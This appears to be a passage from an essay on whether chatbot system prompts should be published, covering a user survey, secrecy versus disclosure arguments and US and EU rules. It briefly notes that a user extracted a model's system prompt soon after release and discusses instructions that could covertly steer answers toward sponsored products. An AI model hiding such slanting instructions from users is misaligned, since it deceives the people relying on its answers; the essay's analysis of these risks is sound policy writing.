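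Only nine participants (8.3%) wanted unrestricted editing. One of the others wrote, "I do not want to act as a developer for the AI." The most popular option was to set preferences without writing a prompt from scratch (20.2%), followed by choosing between presets (14.7%) and letting the prompt adapt automatically (13.8%).

The paper also reports that 27% of participants want to see the full prompt, but this is probably a share of choices rather than of people. Participants picked an average of 3.44 moments at which they would like information, such as first use or after an update, and chose a format for each. Across all moments, they chose the full text 27.0% of the time and a summary 22.8%. The preferred format varied by moment. Participants chose the full text 47.2% of the time for a page in the settings, but preferred summaries at the start of a new chat.

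The sample was small, with 109 people, so the margin of error on the 89% is about 6 percentage points either way. A bigger weakness is that participants knew a lot about AI. On average they rated their knowledge at 62 out of 100, 44% used AI at least daily, and only 12% had been fully unaware that system prompts existed. People who have never heard of system prompts might care less, or they might be more alarmed to find out. Participants had also just divided 100 points among possible risks, such as biased worldviews, which may have made transparency seem more attractive.

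Users can support transparency without taking the time to read a system prompt. The published Fable 5.2 prompt would run to roughly 5,000 words and take about 20 minutes to read. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge that they measured stated preferences, and they cite research showing that most users never change a system's default settings. What users say and what they do also seem to differ with source links, since most chatbot users say they check answers but few open the links.

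### Arguments for secrecy and disclosure

Knowing the exact wording of a safety rule may make it easier to get around. Anthropic evidently takes this risk seriously, because its published Fable 5 prompt tells the model not to explain what triggered a child safety refusal. In the survey, 73% of participants accepted security risks as a valid argument against publishing prompts, and 57% accepted the risk of misuse.

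Keeping a system prompt secret does little to protect a famous product. Pliny posted Fable 5.1's system prompt within hours of the model's release, so people looking for weaknesses could read it. Secrecy may work better for a small company's chatbot, because fewer people will try to extract its prompt. A company can also withhold a few sensitive lines and publish the rest.

Prompts can also have commercial value, since a rival could copy instructions that took months to refine. But a determined rival can extract them as easily as Pliny did, and much of their value probably lies in tool definitions and manuals, from which users would learn little about the slant or tone of an answer. Instructions to promote products are a harder case, because they may be worth a great deal to the company and are also the ones customers most need to know about.

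A third objection is that long technical documents overwhelm people. Neumann and colleagues suggest showing everyone a short summary and putting the full text in the settings. This would help only if the summary were honest. A company that told its chatbot to favour sponsored books could summarise the prompt as "gives friendly, personalised recommendations" without writing anything false. Somebody outside the company would therefore still have to compare the summary with the full text.

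The case for disclosing system prompts rests largely on journalists, researchers and regulators, who can audit a prompt on behalf of everyone else. Willison built a public archive that checks Anthropic's prompts once a day and summarises any changes in bullet points. He uses an OpenAI model for the summaries, partly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions without being swayed by them. Neumann and colleagues want companies to also record who changed a prompt, when and why.

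Auditors can't tell how a model behaves from its system prompt alone. Models don't always follow their prompts, and companies interpret words such as "fair" and "neutral" differently, so auditors need to test answers too. They also need the prompt that is actually in use, which in Grok's case included a line missing from the published prompts.

Disclosure could also help people find bias. In the survey, biased worldviews received more points than any other risk, and one participant worried that users would get a "false impression" that answers were objective. An openly partisan instruction would be easy to spot, but style instructions and facts about the user can also slant answers. A public prompt would contain at most a placeholder for those facts, so people would need to see the version assembled for them.

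The remaining argument is that users can choose products better if they know the instructions. For example, 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic deliberately made Fable 5.2 worse at optimising the low-level code that runs on AI chips. The extracted prompt instructs the model to doubt its own judgement on such code and consult documentation. If that is accurate, programmers who do this work would benefit from knowing it before choosing a model. Most instructions have no such obvious consequence for a purchase, and a customer whose bank offers only one chatbot can't choose another without changing banks.

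### The control users have now

Most users can add instructions but cannot edit those above them. According to the Fable 5 prompt, users of Anthropic's apps can switch web search, deep research, memory and several other features on or off, state preferences about tone and format, and pick a writing style. ChatGPT users can write custom instructions, and they can also build their own versions of ChatGPT, called custom GPTs, by writing a prompt for them. Neumann and colleagues point out that all of these sit below the company's own prompt, which users cannot see or change. They warn that such settings can give people an exaggerated sense of control.

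Programmers who use a model through an API have more freedom, since Anthropic's app prompts don't apply there. Someone who runs an open model on their own computer can write the whole system prompt, though the model's training still limits what the prompt can do.

The settings also differ in how they affect accuracy. Web search can give the model new evidence, and the Fable 5 prompt instructs the model to recommend search when its knowledge may be out of date. A style setting adds no evidence, and a user who asked for short, confident answers may forget after a few weeks that they did.

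Memory makes this harder to notice, because a preference from an old conversation can influence a new one. According to 凤凰网, the extracted Fable 5.2 text bars Claude from saving a request for mindless flattery in long-term memory, which should limit one source of sycophancy. It also bars phrases such as "according to my memory", so that users don't feel watched. Leaving out these phrases may make conversations more comfortable, but it also removes a clue that Claude tailored an answer to the user.

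### What governments require

The US government has addressed this subject through its contracts with vendors. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to write two principles into new contracts for language models, truth-seeking (which includes acknowledging uncertainty) and ideological neutrality. Under the second, vendors must not intentionally build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, according to GovCIO's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. The exception for visible judgements gives vendors a reason to show users any system prompt instructions that introduce them.

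Neumann and colleagues write that some governments require vendors to disclose system prompts. The American rules seem weaker. The executive order of July 2025 lists the system prompt as one of several documents a vendor can disclose to be open about ideological judgements. The memo that followed requires agencies to ask for an acceptable use policy, a description of the model or system, resources for users and a way for users to give feedback, according to ExecutiveGov. Agencies may also ask about training, evaluations and changes made by third parties.

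Federal News Network's *OMB sets procurement guardrails for buying AI tools* (2025) says that agencies should not demand sensitive technical data such as model weights. If an agency buys through a reseller, what it learns depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* that the memo doesn't ban any particular model. Lawfare criticises it for letting vendors assess their own performance and for treating existing contracts leniently. The memo's requirements give information to the agencies that buy chatbots but don't entitle the public to read anything.

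Laws that protect the public mostly deal with telling users that they are talking to a machine. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to make this clear unless it is obvious, and set August 2026 as the starting date. California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires a notice if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. Maine has a similar rule for chatbots in commerce. A company can meet these requirements with one sentence on the screen and still keep its system prompt secret.

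### Whether reading the prompt improves judgement

Neumann and colleagues asked people what they wanted to see, but did not test whether seeing it would help them judge answers. They cite work by Karny and colleagues suggesting that users don't yet understand how system prompts influence a chatbot, and call that work a first step towards comparing people's expectations with what models do.

Experiments on hidden persuasion offer some indirect evidence. In one, by Salvi and colleagues, a warning and "Sponsored" labels did little to change which books people chose. Seeing the prompt could help readers more than a label if it showed the method, such as an instruction to describe other books less favourably. It could also help less, because readers would have to remember the instruction and work out which sentences it had affected.

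One risk of disclosure is that it would only raise trust. When asked why they wanted transparency, participants in the survey most often chose feeling confident that the system was open about how it worked. A company could satisfy that wish by publishing a reassuring prompt, and people might then also be more likely to believe the system's wrong answers.

A useful experiment would give people the same mixture of right and wrong answers, along with the full system prompt, a short summary of it or nothing. Some of the wrong answers should result from an instruction in the prompt and others from ordinary mistakes by the model. If people who read the prompt rejected more of the errors caused by the instruction and still accepted the right answers, disclosure would have improved their judgement. The prompt would contain no clue to the ordinary mistakes, and readers who felt reassured by it might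 accept more of them.
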